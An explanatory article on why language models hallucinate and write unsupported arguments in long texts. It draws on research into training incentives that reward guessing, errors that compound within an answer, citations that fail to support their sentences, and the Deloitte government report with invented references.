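# Hallucination and Unsupported Argument in Long Texts Written by Language Models

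## What makes a long text unsupported

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue any piece of writing it receives. Such models now write encyclopedia articles, research reports and fact-checks that run to thousands of words. These texts usually read well, which can hide two kinds of failure. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in the sources available to it. An unsupported argument is a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence in the text, even if every stated fact is true.

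Hallucination and unsupported argument need separate names because fixing the first can leave the second in place. For example, the writer of a fact-checking article takes a public claim, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, such as "true", "false" or "not enough information". Even if its figures are accurate, the article fails its readers if they cannot see how the figures lead to the verdict.

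### How a language model writes

A language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program adds one of the likely tokens to the end and repeats the calculation. A 3,000-word article takes several thousand of these steps. If the text ends with "Road deaths in the city fell from 40 to", dozens of numbers would make a grammatical sentence but only one would be correct, and the procedure does not include looking it up.

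If the user supplies no documents, the choice depends on what the model has memorised from training. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that the leading models encode nearly all facts but struggle to recall many of them, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model never learned the right one.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US government's standards institute, traces false output to this design. A model approximates the statistical patterns of its training text, which often produces a correct sentence but sometimes doesn't. The guidance notes that this matters particularly for open-ended requests for long answers. Word-by-word writing can't be the whole explanation, because people also speak one word at a time, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out. That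 paper attributes hallucination to the way training fits a model to the distribution of language.

In retrieval, a search component finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the text that the model reads before it starts to write. The model then writes token by token, as it would without retrieval. The passages make some continuations much more likely than others, but the model can still draw on memorised knowledge in the middle of a sentence.

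Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, accept that retrieval substantially reduces hallucination when the answer is a fact in some document, but they also list problems it leaves unsolved. A model can misread a passage, or fail to resolve a conflict between two passages or between a passage and its memorised knowledge. Retrieval also does not help when the answer has to be inferred. This last limit matters for fact-checking, because often no existing document states the verdict on a new claim.

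*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent as repeatedly choosing whether to search the web, fetch a page or stop. When it stops searching, it turns the pages it has gathered into a long structured report. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer such systems, and according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), their designs increasingly converge on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

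*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives a formal description in which a research agent writes its final report from its own plans, analyses and interim summaries as well as the pages it read. A sentence in the report may therefore rest on a note that the agent wrote many steps earlier, and that note may not match any page.

Agents also make unsupported claims when they can't find all the evidence a report needs. Suppose a user asks for a table of ten cities and the agent finds figures for eight. The agent often fills the gap from memorised knowledge, which Yu and colleagues call "synthesis hallucination". They ran two agents on research tasks and had GPT-5 classify the errors. GPT-5 found synthesis hallucination in 25 of 100 reports from an agent that ran on GPT-5, and in 80 of 100 from one that ran on Step-3.5-Flash. The agents differ in both software and model, so the difference in results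 can't be attributed to either one alone. GPT-5 was also judging reports from an agent that ran on the same model.

### Senses of "hallucination"

Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. When people began using models without a source document, the word came to mean a fluent but false statement.

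These senses can give opposite results on the same sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher may count that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher may count it as correct.

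They propose to fix this by requiring every definition to specify three things. The reference world determines what counts as true, and can be a single document, a database or reality at large. The view is the part of that world the model can see. The conflict policy determines which source to trust when two disagree. Given these, a truth function T assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to each atomic claim in a text, meaning each statement small enough to check as a single fact. A text written in response to an input x contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in it.

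Definitions of hallucination differ on "unknown" claims. Liu and colleagues do not count them as hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes furthest in the other direction and counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Definitions of the subtypes vary too. An "extrinsic" hallucination is usually one that the source can neither confirm nor refute, but Kalai and colleagues use the term for one that contradicts the training data or external reality.

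Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, so a model that answers "I don't know" would be abstaining, not hallucinating. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A headline such as "hallucinations down 40%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

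NIST prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination", partly because commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes a human experience to a machine. Its definition includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same text. NIST also warns of "confabulated logic or citations" that make a wrong answer look justified.

Factual accuracy and faithfulness to sources are different abilities in practice as well as by definition. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite from Google, scored 15 models separately on answering from memory and on writing long answers that stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on memory and 36.2% on staying within the document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7% and 69.9%. The memory questions were deliberately hard, so none of these figures is an everyday error rate.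 The models can still be compared, and the comparison shows that users can infer very little from a model's general knowledge score about whether it will stick to the documents it receives.

The wide definition of hallucination, which covers statements without a basis as well as false ones, is the useful one for a long text with sources. It also catches harmless background, such as a correct remark about which country a city is in, but readers can't tell such background from invention unless they search for themselves. A statement is grounded when a source that the reader can check supports it. Readers of a fact-check need this support, regardless of what the model learned in training.

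### The parts of an argument

An argument needs more than grounded statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another, the conclusion. This support varies in strength. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, so no additional fact can overturn it. In an abductive argument, the conclusion is whatever best explains the known facts, so one new fact may overturn it. Claims about what caused a fall in road deaths nearly always rest on abductive arguments.

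The best-known account of how support works is in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Toulmin imagined someone challenging an assertion by asking "What have you got to go on?" The answer is evidence, which Toulmin called data and later grounds. But the challenger may accept the evidence and still ask "How do you get there?" More evidence can't answer this, because the same question arises about each new item. The answer has to be what Toulmin called a warrant, a rule that justifies the step from this sort of evidence to this sort of conclusion.

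In one of Toulmin's examples, a prosecutor claims that a man named Wilkinson broke the Road Traffic Acts. The grounds are that two policemen timed him at 45 miles per hour in a built-up area. The warrant is that anyone who drives at more than 30 in a built-up area commits an offence. Nobody in court needs to state the warrant, and Toulmin observed that people generally state their grounds and leave their warrants implicit. Leaving a warrant implicit works only if the reader would supply the same one as the writer.

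Two more parts, the qualifier and the rebuttal, deal with an argument's strength and exceptions. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim et al., 2026) illustrates the parts with a city debating protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should build them, the grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces crash risk. The qualifier limits the claim ("especially on busy urban corridors"). The rebuttal names a condition under which the claim may not hold, here a street where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access. Setting out the parts lets a reader disagree with a specific one, for example by accepting the injury figures but doubting that the lanes explain them.

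### An invented example: the bus lanes

The following example and its sources are invented. A politician claims that new bus lanes halved the city's road deaths. A model has to write a fact-check from three documents. Police statistics show that road deaths fell from 40 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. A transport authority notice gives November 2025 as the lanes' opening date. A national survey shows that road deaths also halved over the same period in similar cities that built no bus lanes.

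Suppose the article contains this sentence:

> A 2024 study by the national road safety institute found that bus lanes cut deaths by a third.

None of the three documents mentions such a study, and it does not exist. Citing it is clearly a hallucination, and would still be one if bus lanes somewhere did cut deaths by a third, because the reader has no study to consult.

A different article gets the number right:

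> Road deaths fell from 40 in 2023 to 20 in 2025 (source: transport authority notice).

The death figure is correct and the notice cited for it is real, but the notice contains only an opening date. The sentence therefore lacks citation support, meaning that the cited source does not back it. The figure would still pass a check against all three documents together. A careful reader who opens the notice will find no mention of deaths, and will have to either distrust a correct number or take it on faith.

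The next article has no invented study and no misplaced source:

The claim that the bus lanes halved road deaths is false. Deaths fell from 40 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, but the lanes didn't open until November 2025, and deaths also halved in similar cities without bus lanes.

Every statement is accurate and the verdict is right. But the last word could be changed to "true" without changing any of the three facts, and a reader who likes bus lanes might not notice anything odd. The text is missing a warrant, the reasoning that connects the facts to the verdict. Most people can work it out for themselves from three facts, but not in a 3,000-word article with sixty. This is one reason professional fact-checkers expect an article to show how its evidence leads to its verdict.

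The last defect is a lack of evidence dependence, which means that the verdict stays the same when the evidence for it goes away. Suppose someone edits the documents so that the lanes opened in January 2024 and deaths in the similar cities stayed flat. The politician's claim is now quite plausible, but the model still answers "false". Its verdict evidently did not come from the documents. It may have come from memorised knowledge, such as years of sceptical news coverage of bus lanes. Nobody can detect this defect from a single article, however well argued. It takes a second run with different evidence, and the difference must be one that ought to change the verdict.

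A sound article could put its case in one paragraph:

> The bus lanes did not halve road deaths. Deaths did halve, from 40 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, but the lanes opened in November 2025, so they can have affected at most two months of that year's figure. At the 2023 rate, about seven people would have died in two months. Even if the lanes had prevented all seven deaths, 13 of the 20 fewer deaths would need another explanation. Deaths also halved in similar cities without bus lanes, which suggests a shared cause. The lanes may have had a small effect at the end of the year, but these figures are not enough to tell.

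The grounds are the same three facts as in the bare list. The first warrant, that a measure cannot prevent deaths before it exists, is beyond reasonable dispute. Together with a little arithmetic, which assumes that deaths in 2023 were spread evenly over the year, it is enough to refute the word "halved". The second, weaker warrant is that if deaths fall just as much where a measure is absent, the measure probably did not cause the fall. This step is abductive, hence the qualifier "suggests". It also has a rebuttal. If the other cities had all lowered their speed limits in those years and this one had not, the falls could have different causes, and the comparison would count for much less, though the argument from the opening date would still hold.

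## Why models write unsupported statements, and why one leads to another

None of the three bus-lane documents mentions a 2024 study by a road safety institute, so something else must have made the model likely to cite one. Part of the cause is how developers train and test models, which affects one-line answers as much as articles. The other part is that a model continues from its own earlier sentences, so it can use a study it invented in the second paragraph when it writes the third.

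### Errors that training makes likely

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues explain how training leads models to write unsupported statements. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The analysis starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. Because false statements in the training text would cause some errors, Kalai and colleagues assume that the text contains none, and prove that the model would still write false statements after pretraining.

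The proof links writing to a simpler task, which is to look at a finished statement and label it valid or invalid. Imagine a test of this task in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take the test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then puts a floor under how often the model writes errors:

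> writing error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

|V| is the number of valid statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small. For someone's birthday, 364 dates are wrong and two responses are valid, the right date and "I don't know", which makes the ratio about 0.5%. The calibration gap compares the statements that the model rates above the threshold with real text: it is the difference between the total probability that each gives them. If a model mislabels 10% of the birthday items and its calibration gap is near zero, at least 19% of its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

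The doubling arises because a false statement with a probability above 1/|E| appears in the model's writing at least that often but makes up only half that share of the test. The model can also fail the test by giving a true statement too low a probability. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below that threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can hold very little of that total, since there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so most of it goes to errors.

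A model could avoid the lower bound on errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then fit real language very poorly, and pretraining optimises fit. A model with a large calibration gap could also avoid the bound, but Kalai and colleagues show that whenever there is a gap, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the fit, so pretraining tends to close it.

The test is harder for some kinds of fact than for others. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognise a valid spelling from others it has learned. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw the date has to guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many species in a sample of animals appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. The share of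 animals in the sample that are the only one of their species estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet seen.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a well-calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the exact bound is about two percentage points lower. Kalai and colleagues also construct a learning procedure whose error rate is barely above the share of facts that appear only once, so the bound is close to the lowest achievable error rate. Country capitals and Einstein's birthday appear constantly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

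Not every error fits this pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model processes chunks such as "SEE" instead of letters, so it is poorly suited to counting them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Invented references also fit the pattern poorly, because most publications appear in many places. The next section covers what later training contributes to them.

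The theorem covers only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, because a finished system can abstain. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates, although it would be of little use for writing articles. Post-training teaches base models to follow instructions and could also teach them to admit ignorance. The theorem does not explain why so many models still guess after post-training.

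### Tests that reward guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep hallucinating because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can only help. If a model is asked for someone's birthday, a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text. On its ten-point scale,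 an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with errors.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The last two columns below give the results per 100 questions with penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
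|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Anything more than a negligible penalty for wrong answers reverses the order.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the question itself should state the penalty. In their preprint, the question sets a confidence target t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 0.75 an error therefore costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint prints this penalty as 2, which contradicts its own formula.)

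Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain and score 0. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent scheme that is easier to explain, in which errors score 0 and abstaining scores 0.75.

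Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On ordinary accuracy, all four models tested scored worse with the safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 71% to 61% and Grok 4 from 49% to 36%, with smaller drops for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who selects by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. When abstaining earned half a point, as stated in the question, all four models scored better with the safeguard than without it.

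Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make them good judges of their chances of being right, though. With the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. The experiment also doesn't show how much hallucination the usual grading causes, because Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each rule and compare the results. It is hard to dispute that the incentive exists, but its size is a guess. A later section covers the separate matter of rewarding abstention during training.

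All of this concerns short questions. In an article, leaving out a doubtful sentence is the equivalent of answering "I don't know". A grader who rewards coverage and does not deduct for errors would presumably encourage models to include such sentences, just as grading short answers on accuracy encourages them to guess.

### How one unsupported claim leads to the next

Under the theorem, a whole text counts as an error if it contains a single falsehood, which is a harsh standard for an article. If an article makes 60 statements and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that it contains at least one falsehood is about 70%. But the statements in an article are not independent. Once a model has written "A 2024 study by the national road safety institute found that", it has to supply a finding to complete the sentence, and it might well give a sample size in the next one,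 since writers very rarely stop at that point to say that the study doesn't exist.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to measure this effect in open models from three families, mainly Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (a measure of model size). The models wrote long answers from memory, without source documents. Claude then split each answer into atomic claims, searched the web for each one, and labelled it unsupported if the search did not back it. No human spot-checked these labels.

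The analysis needs something to compare each model with, token by token, and Chakrabarti uses a larger model, usually from the same family. The paper calls this model an "oracle", but it makes mistakes too. For each candidate next token x, the disagreement between the two models is

> δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the smaller model's probability and p_O the larger model's. A positive δ means that the smaller model rates the token higher than the larger one does.

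Suppose a sentence so far reads "The lanes opened in", and only two continuations are possible. The smaller model gives "November" and "January" 50% each, while the larger model gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for "November" and +1.61 for "January". The average of the two, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, is 0.51. Chakrabarti calls this average gap bias. The variance of δ around it is 1.21, which is the risk. The mean squared disagreement equals the squared bias plus the risk, here 0.26 + 1.21 = 1.47.

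Most of the disagreement in this example is risk. The larger model gives one month a much higher probability than the other, while the smaller model gives them about equal probability. Once the smaller model picks a month, that choice is part of the text. If it picks "January", everything after it has to fit January.

A model's own uncertainty is different from risk. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. For the 50–50 split, the entropy is 0.69. If the larger model also split its probability 50–50, the entropy would still be 0.69, but δ would be zero for both months and there would be no risk. Risk therefore can't be determined from entropy alone, because it also depends on the larger model.

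Entropy and risk both jump at the first unsupported claim in an answer, but entropy falls back faster. For Qwen3-8B, entropy averaged 0.57 just before the claim, reached 1.39 at its first token and settled at 0.63. The square root of the risk rose from 0.75 to 1.51 and fell back to 0.82. In the four Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, entropy lost half of its jump within one token, while the risk measure took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. The quick recovery makes sense because entropy reflects only how predictable the next token is, and an invented date is as easy to continue fluently as a real one. Risk falls more slowly because the larger model's predictions from the same text continue to differ for a while.

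"A while" here means four or five tokens, or roughly three words. Both measures also end up about 10% above where they started, so these averages do not support the impression, given by the paper's abstract, that a hidden risk persists through the rest of the answer. The fast recovery of entropy is the better-supported half of the finding, because it also appeared when Chakrabarti replaced the reference model with DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model from a different family.

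The claim-level results are more informative than the token measurements. Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. For Qwen3-0.6B, the chance was 80% after an unsupported claim and 74% after a supported one, a relative risk (the ratio of the two) of 1.08. For Qwen3-8B, it was 50% and 29%, a relative risk of 1.71. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims in both cases, but its chance of making one rose more after a previous one.

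These ratios come only from answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes subjects the model knew nothing about. Without that restriction the ratio for Qwen3-8B is 2.85, so hard subjects explain much of the raw clustering. Hard topics within a subject probably explain some of the rest, because a single biography can cover a famous career and an obscure childhood, and the claims about the childhood tend to come one after another.

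To test cause and effect, Chakrabarti intervened as the models wrote. The larger model ran alongside the smaller one. Wherever the smaller model gave the larger one's most probable token a much lower probability than the larger one did, a formula altered the smaller model's probabilities for the next few tokens. This cut the variance of δ, by roughly half in the best settings, without changing its average. In effect, it made the smaller model less likely to pick any token for which the two models' probabilities differed unusually widely, whichever model gave it the higher probability.

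The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell in all six models that Chakrabarti tested, by 35% to 74% in relative terms. It fell from 35% to 13% in Qwen3-8B, from 61% to 39% in OLMo-3-7B and from 46% to 12% in Llama-3.2-3B. The answers stayed the same length and made nearly as many claims, so the drop was not just a result of making fewer claims.

This large effect is evidence that what happens during writing matters. The method is impractical as a remedy because it needs a better model at every token, and anyone who has one could let it write the article. Chakrabarti presents the result as a ceiling. The experiment also has weaknesses: the Qwen and OLMo runs had only about 20 answers per model, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

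A deeper problem is that the formula uses the larger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti replies that the formula suppresses lucky draws as well as unlucky ones. Increasing the variance also brought no improvement in the four Qwen and OLMo models. The two Llama models can't be used for this check because a technical limit turned the intended increase into a decrease. Chakrabarti's reply is somewhat convincing, but I would want the experiment repeated with more answers before relying on the 74%.

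A narrower version of the experiment changed only the words between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was already unsupported, so almost any change to those words would have prevented some of these errors. Even without a change, Qwen3-8B follows an unsupported claim with a supported one about half the time.

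In the same paper, Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a detection method explained in a later section, on the four smaller Qwen3 models. The method has a model answer the same prompt many times and measures how far the answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. These follow-on claims outnumbered the first ones almost four to one, 10,900 to 2,858. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors of this kind miss most of the errors.

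"Blind" is too strong, because the comparison leaves out supported claims and so can't show whether follow-on errors score as low as true statements do. The low scores may also come from how the method treats neutral answers. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 answers to the same prompt and sorted the answers by whether they back the claim, contradict it or are neutral. If none of those answers mentions an invented detail, they are all neutral, and the method counts that as agreement. Either way, a low score on a sentence late in an article is weak evidence that the sentence is true.

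### Are larger models less reliable?

On LongFact++, the largest set of prompts in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, larger models make fewer errors in long texts. The paper's abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable," which readers could easily take to mean the opposite.

For each model, Chakrabarti gives the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise from start to end. The last column shows the approximate rate at the end, which is the start rate multiplied by one plus the rise.

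| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

Qwen3-32B's error rate more than doubles over an answer, while Qwen3-0.6B's rises by about a seventh. But the larger model's last claims are still much more reliable than the smaller model's first ones. Averaged over whole answers, 25% of Qwen3-32B's claims are unsupported, compared with 63% of Qwen3-0.6B's.

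Relative rise can also mislead when models start with different shares of unsupported claims. If 63% of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, that share can rise by at most 59% before it reaches 100%, so Qwen3-0.6B could not have matched the larger Qwen3 model's 153% rise. The same limit inflates the paper's headline figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B. That comparison uses a set of biographies on which 90% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, which left it little room to get worse.

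Chakrabarti also reports the decline on a log-odds scale, which has no such ceiling. On LongFact++ the slope goes from 0.40 for the smallest model to 1.00 for Qwen3-4B, then stays roughly level, reaching 1.14 for Qwen3-32B. So the decline steepens with size, but mostly among models that are very small by today's standards.

One comparison gives the title more support. On 48 prompts about topics that real users had asked chatbots about, web pages supported 42% of Qwen3-14B's claims and 37% of Qwen3-32B's. The same calculation gives an unsupported share of about 85% by the end of an answer for the 32B model, against 70% for the 14B. However, Chakrabarti chose these prompts from the middle range of difficulty, and one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

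Tests of much larger models suggest that errors decrease with size. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 950 questions on law, research, medicine and coding. Each question starts a three-turn conversation, and the models have to cite sources for their factual claims except in the coding tasks. Without web search, the hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. It also fell across the three Claude 4.5 models, from 80% for Haiku to 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. The rates are so high partly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and counted a claim as a hallucination if either its reference or its content failed the check.

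Chakrabarti's evidence suggests that larger models start well ahead of smaller ones but lose more of that lead as they write. This is still a reason to choose a larger model for a long article, and to check the end as carefully as the beginning.

### Errors late in summaries and conversations

Chakrabarti's models wrote from memory. Fact-checks and research reports draw on documents, so it matters whether the end of a text is also less reliable when the model has the source. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* with summaries of Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and with scientific papers and government reports.

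Yang and colleagues split each summary into atomic claims. A separate model compared each claim with one piece of the source document at a time and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly that piece supported it. They kept each claim's highest score, then cut each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. For Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of the 8,000-token articles, the averages from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last part scored lowest, or tied for lowest, at every source length. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to fall towards the end.

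Mistral-7B mostly did not show this decline. At six of the eight source lengths, its last part scored as well as the average of the other parts or slightly better. Mistral-7B also writes one token at a time, so the decline is not a necessary result of writing that way.

Yang and colleagues looked for the difference in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it calculates the next one. As their summaries got longer, most models gave more weight to the summary so far and less to the source. Mistral's attention stayed about the same throughout. The explanation is plausible and fits the idea that a model builds on its own words, but it rests on a correlation across a handful of models, and Mistral could differ from the rest in other ways.

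The scoring method might also make endings look worse than they are, because a closing sentence often combines several parts of a document, and no single piece of the source would fully support it. A comparison with human-written summaries of news articles partly addresses this concern. Their scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, whereas Llama's dropped below 0.6. The scores are averages of a model's ratings, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 39% of the claims were false.

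Errors that carry over can be observed more directly in conversations, because a wrong reference is easy to recognise when it reappears. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in conversations about law, research and medicine. In the research conversations, they also counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%). The other models' rates were between these two or slightly below Claude's.

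Repeated wrong references are hard to explain as fresh guesses, so they are good evidence that models reuse their own mistakes, but they make up a minority of the wrong references. A language model with access to the whole conversation wrote the follow-up questions, so some of them may have steered the conversation back to a bad source.

In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that coding conversations start broad ("build X") and narrow to a specific repair, which leaves the model less room to invent things. The later turns had just as much history to build on, so here the difficulty of the task mattered more than any errors carried over.

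### Missing knowledge or accumulated error?

Kalai and colleagues and Chakrabarti agree about how unsupported statements start. A model reaches a point where it knows little and several continuations look possible, and it picks one instead of abstaining. Chakrabarti's results fit this explanation, since entropy jumps at the first unsupported claim, and larger models, which retain more facts, make fewer errors at the start of an answer.

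A finding by Fan and colleagues fits the knowledge account well. They asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. They suggest that a real but obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, just enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented title leaves none.

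The theorem of Kalai and colleagues doesn't address the order of claims, so it gives no reason to expect the fiftieth claim to be worse than the fifth. The build-up account predicts that it will be. But the knowledge account can also explain such a decline, because writers tend to put what they know best first. A biography, for example, opens with the subject's famous achievements and gets to the minor appointments later. If models write this way, errors will become more common towards the end and cluster together even if no error causes another.

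Chakrabarti partly answers this. On the prompts from real conversations, errors in 10 of the 11 models also rose over the course of answers about subjects that have a Wikipedia page, so the obscurity of the subject as a whole doesn't explain the rise. Obscurity could still play a part, since even a well-documented subject has obscure details.

Summaries are a better place to look because the supplied document contains all the facts, so the model can't run out of them in the same way. The most suggestive result comes from one of the remedies that Yang and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B, in which the model summarised each chunk of a 7,000-token article separately and then merged the partial summaries. With the ordinary method, the last fifth of the summary scored 10 points below the average of the rest. With chunking, the gap shrank to 2 points, and the score of the last fifth rose from 0.64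 to 0.75. Chunking should not have helped so much if the decline came only from saving the hardest material for last. But the result covers only one model and one source length, and merging gives the model a second pass over its text, which may have helped for other reasons. A cleaner test would have a model cover the same facts in different orders and check whether the errors occur on the same facts each time or always near the end.

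## Citations that do not support the sentence they follow

Few readers check every sentence of a long text, so they rely on its citations, which can mislead them in three ways. The source may not exist, like the road safety study in the bus-lane example. It may exist but not support the sentence, like the transport notice cited for a death figure. Or it may support the sentence although the model never used it. In that case, the model has written the sentence from memorised knowledge and then attached a source that seems to fit, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Readers can catch a missing or irrelevant source by looking it up, but they cannot detect post-rationalisation from the text.

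### A government report with invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that enforces the obligations of jobseekers on benefits. The fee was A$440,000 (about US$290,000), according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). The department published the review in July 2025. In August a journalist sent the department a list of references in the review that did not seem to exist.

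The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released its correspondence about the errors. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither exists. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the Australian constitution. A false reference that names a real author and her subject is hard to detect without checking a library catalogue.

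Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte cited it to support a principle of modular software design. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on social security.

According to a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte attributed a quotation from a judge to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, misspelled the judge's name, and in three places gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

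Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department asked Deloitte to refund the final A$97,587.11 instalment of its fee. Deloitte apologised and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

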